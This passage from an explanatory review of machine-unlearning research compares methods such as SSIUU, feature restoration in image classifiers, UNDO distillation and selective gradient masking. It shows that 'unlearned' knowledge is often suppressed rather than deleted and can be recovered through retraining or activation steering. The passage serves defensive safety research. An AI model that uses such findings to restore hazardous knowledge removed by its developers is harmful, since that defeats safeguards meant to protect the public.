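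More direct evidence that the facts were still in the Llama model comes from its intermediate layers. The researchers passed the activations from these layers through the model's output stage and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a random wrong one. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, it did so only about 20 percent of the time in some late layers, compared with the 50 percent expected from a model without the facts. The network could not score the right answer lower so consistently unless it still encoded which answer was right.

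Unlearning in these models strengthened neurons that oppose a fact more than it weakened those that support it. The opposing influence appeared mainly in the queries and keys, the parts of attention that determine which earlier words influence each position. Masks there can cut the path between a name and the facts about it.

To discourage masking, Yang, Kim and colleagues then developed SSIUU, a method that adds a penalty whenever the influence of opposing neurons changes between training steps. With this penalty, the influence of supporting neurons fell in many parts of the network, not just in the last layers as before. After the same partial retraining, accuracy on the remaining facts was 15 percent in Llama and 5 percent in Qwen, compared with 48 and 28 percent for the method SSIUU builds on. On questions about invented authors, the advantage was smaller, and it disappeared when the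 retraining used harmless data.

This intervention supports the argument that gradient descent hides knowledge when hiding it is easier than deleting it, and does so better than most observations of finished networks. Training weakened the supporting neurons once the easier route was closed, so deletion had been possible before. But the easier route consisted of many opposing neurons, so the result fits distributed suppression at least as well as it fits a single gate.

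### What a restoration test restores

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested image classifiers for surviving knowledge without retraining them. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a very large image collection, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and applied twelve unlearning methods to one of those classes, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features most specific to birds. They then pushed those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model and checked whether the classifier predicted "bird" again.

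On birds, eight of the twelve methods gave restored accuracy above 80 percent in at least one layer, and three reached 100 percent in every layer tested. The clearest exception was EU-K, which resets whole layers to new starting values and had zero restored accuracy throughout.

The test is less conclusive than these figures suggest. The formula for each feature is

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

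If the feature is 2 in the unlearned model and 3 in the original, its new value is 12, far beyond what either model produces. The information that the picture shows a bird also comes from the original model. The test therefore shows that the later layers still respond to strong bird features, but it gives little evidence of whether the unlearned model can compute those features itself.

One of the twelve methods started again from the pretrained network and fine-tuned it on only the other nine classes, so this classifier had never learned the label from bird pictures. Restoration still brought it to more than 95 percent. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general features of birds learned in pretraining, which is likely. But if restoration works this well on a classifier that never trained on the class, the test can't show whether a method hid or deleted what fine-tuning taught. The results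 fit suppression near the output and don't favour any one of the three accounts. The zero for EU-K does agree with the results for the students that copied an oracle, since in both cases replacing weights removed what adjusting them had left.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

The student that started from random weights learned from a perfect teacher, which developers don't have. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore replaced that teacher with an ordinary unlearned model. One of their methods trained the model to spread its guesses evenly on the forbidden material. In the arithmetic version, this cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to about 1 percent, and on addition and subtraction from 88 to 80 percent. They then trained a randomly initialized network to copy this unlearned model.

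The copies relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained only on permitted data. A copy learns from a masked model's outputs, not its weights, so it never receives the knowledge hidden behind the mask. The benefit also depends on the quality of the model being copied. It was smaller with RMU, which had reached only 62 percent on the permitted arithmetic and 7 percent on the forbidden kind.

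Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned one and repairing it, a method they call UNDO:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. Repair trains the damaged network to copy the unlearned one. The address network shows why shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work. With the gate at 4 and four copies of 1 behind each forbidden address, every forbidden score is 0. An α of 0.6 shrinks the gate to 1.6 and each copy to 0.4, so those scores are still 0. The permitted answers, which the gate doesn't touch, drop from 4 to 1.6. Only the permitted answers now differ from the unlearned network's, so repair rebuilds those and leaves the forbidden copies at 0.4. The forbidden copies get no learning signal to restore them, for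 the same reason that they get none to erase them during unlearning.

In the language version, an α of 0.2 was enough to noticeably slow the relearning of Korean, but the arithmetic version needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

It worked less well on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, which the researchers could repair with only 300 million tokens, 0.015 percent of the amount in its original training. Accuracy on MMLU was 55 percent before the damage. After repair it was 49 percent with an α of 0.25, 37 percent with 0.35, and 25 percent with 0.6, the same as guessing. At 0.25, the model relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but the balance between robustness and general ability was about the same as with other methods. The researchers attribute this to too little repair and expect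 developers with the original data and more computing power to do better.

The success of copying into a fresh network supports the earlier argument that thorough removal may mean rebuilding, at least for abilities as broad as a language. It doesn't settle whether training hides an ability with a single gate or many small shifts, because neither carries over to the fresh network.

### Giving a topic its own weights

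Another way to avoid the problem is to decide before training where a topic may go. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one attention head of 32 and 64 feed-forward neurons of 4,096. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), treats articles in three ways:

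- Articles labelled as biology go through the whole network, but may change only the reserved weights.
- Some of the other articles go through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so that it learns to work without them.
- The remaining articles, including any biology that the labels missed, train the network as usual.

When training ends, the developers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

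Deletion is simple here because no retained ability depends on those weights. To measure how much biology knowledge remained elsewhere, Shilov and colleagues retrained several models on a mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps each one needed to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

| How the model lost biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 |
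| Training without the biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Reserved weights (SGTM) | 350 |

Relearning took seven times as many steps with SGTM as with RMU, and as many as with the strictest filter. The filters are the better comparison because RMU is only one of many methods applied after training. SGTM also left the model slightly worse at general text, which could by itself slow relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, its recovery was close to that of the model trained with the looser filter.

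Reserved weights also help with biology that nobody labelled. In a smaller experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. The rule for a single training step suggests that once the reserved neurons respond to Spanish, unlabelled Spanish changes their weights more than it changes the rest, which would explain the result. Consistent with this, gradient measurements showed that Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights even without any masking.

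SGTM supports the view that shared weights are the main obstacle, though it doesn't test the three accounts directly, because the developers carry out the deletion themselves instead of leaving it to gradient descent. They can cleanly remove knowledge that is stored apart from everything else, but the method takes about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability. The largest model was still tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well it predicted text, not what it could do. Developers also have to choose the topic before pretraining begins, so the method can't help with an existing model.
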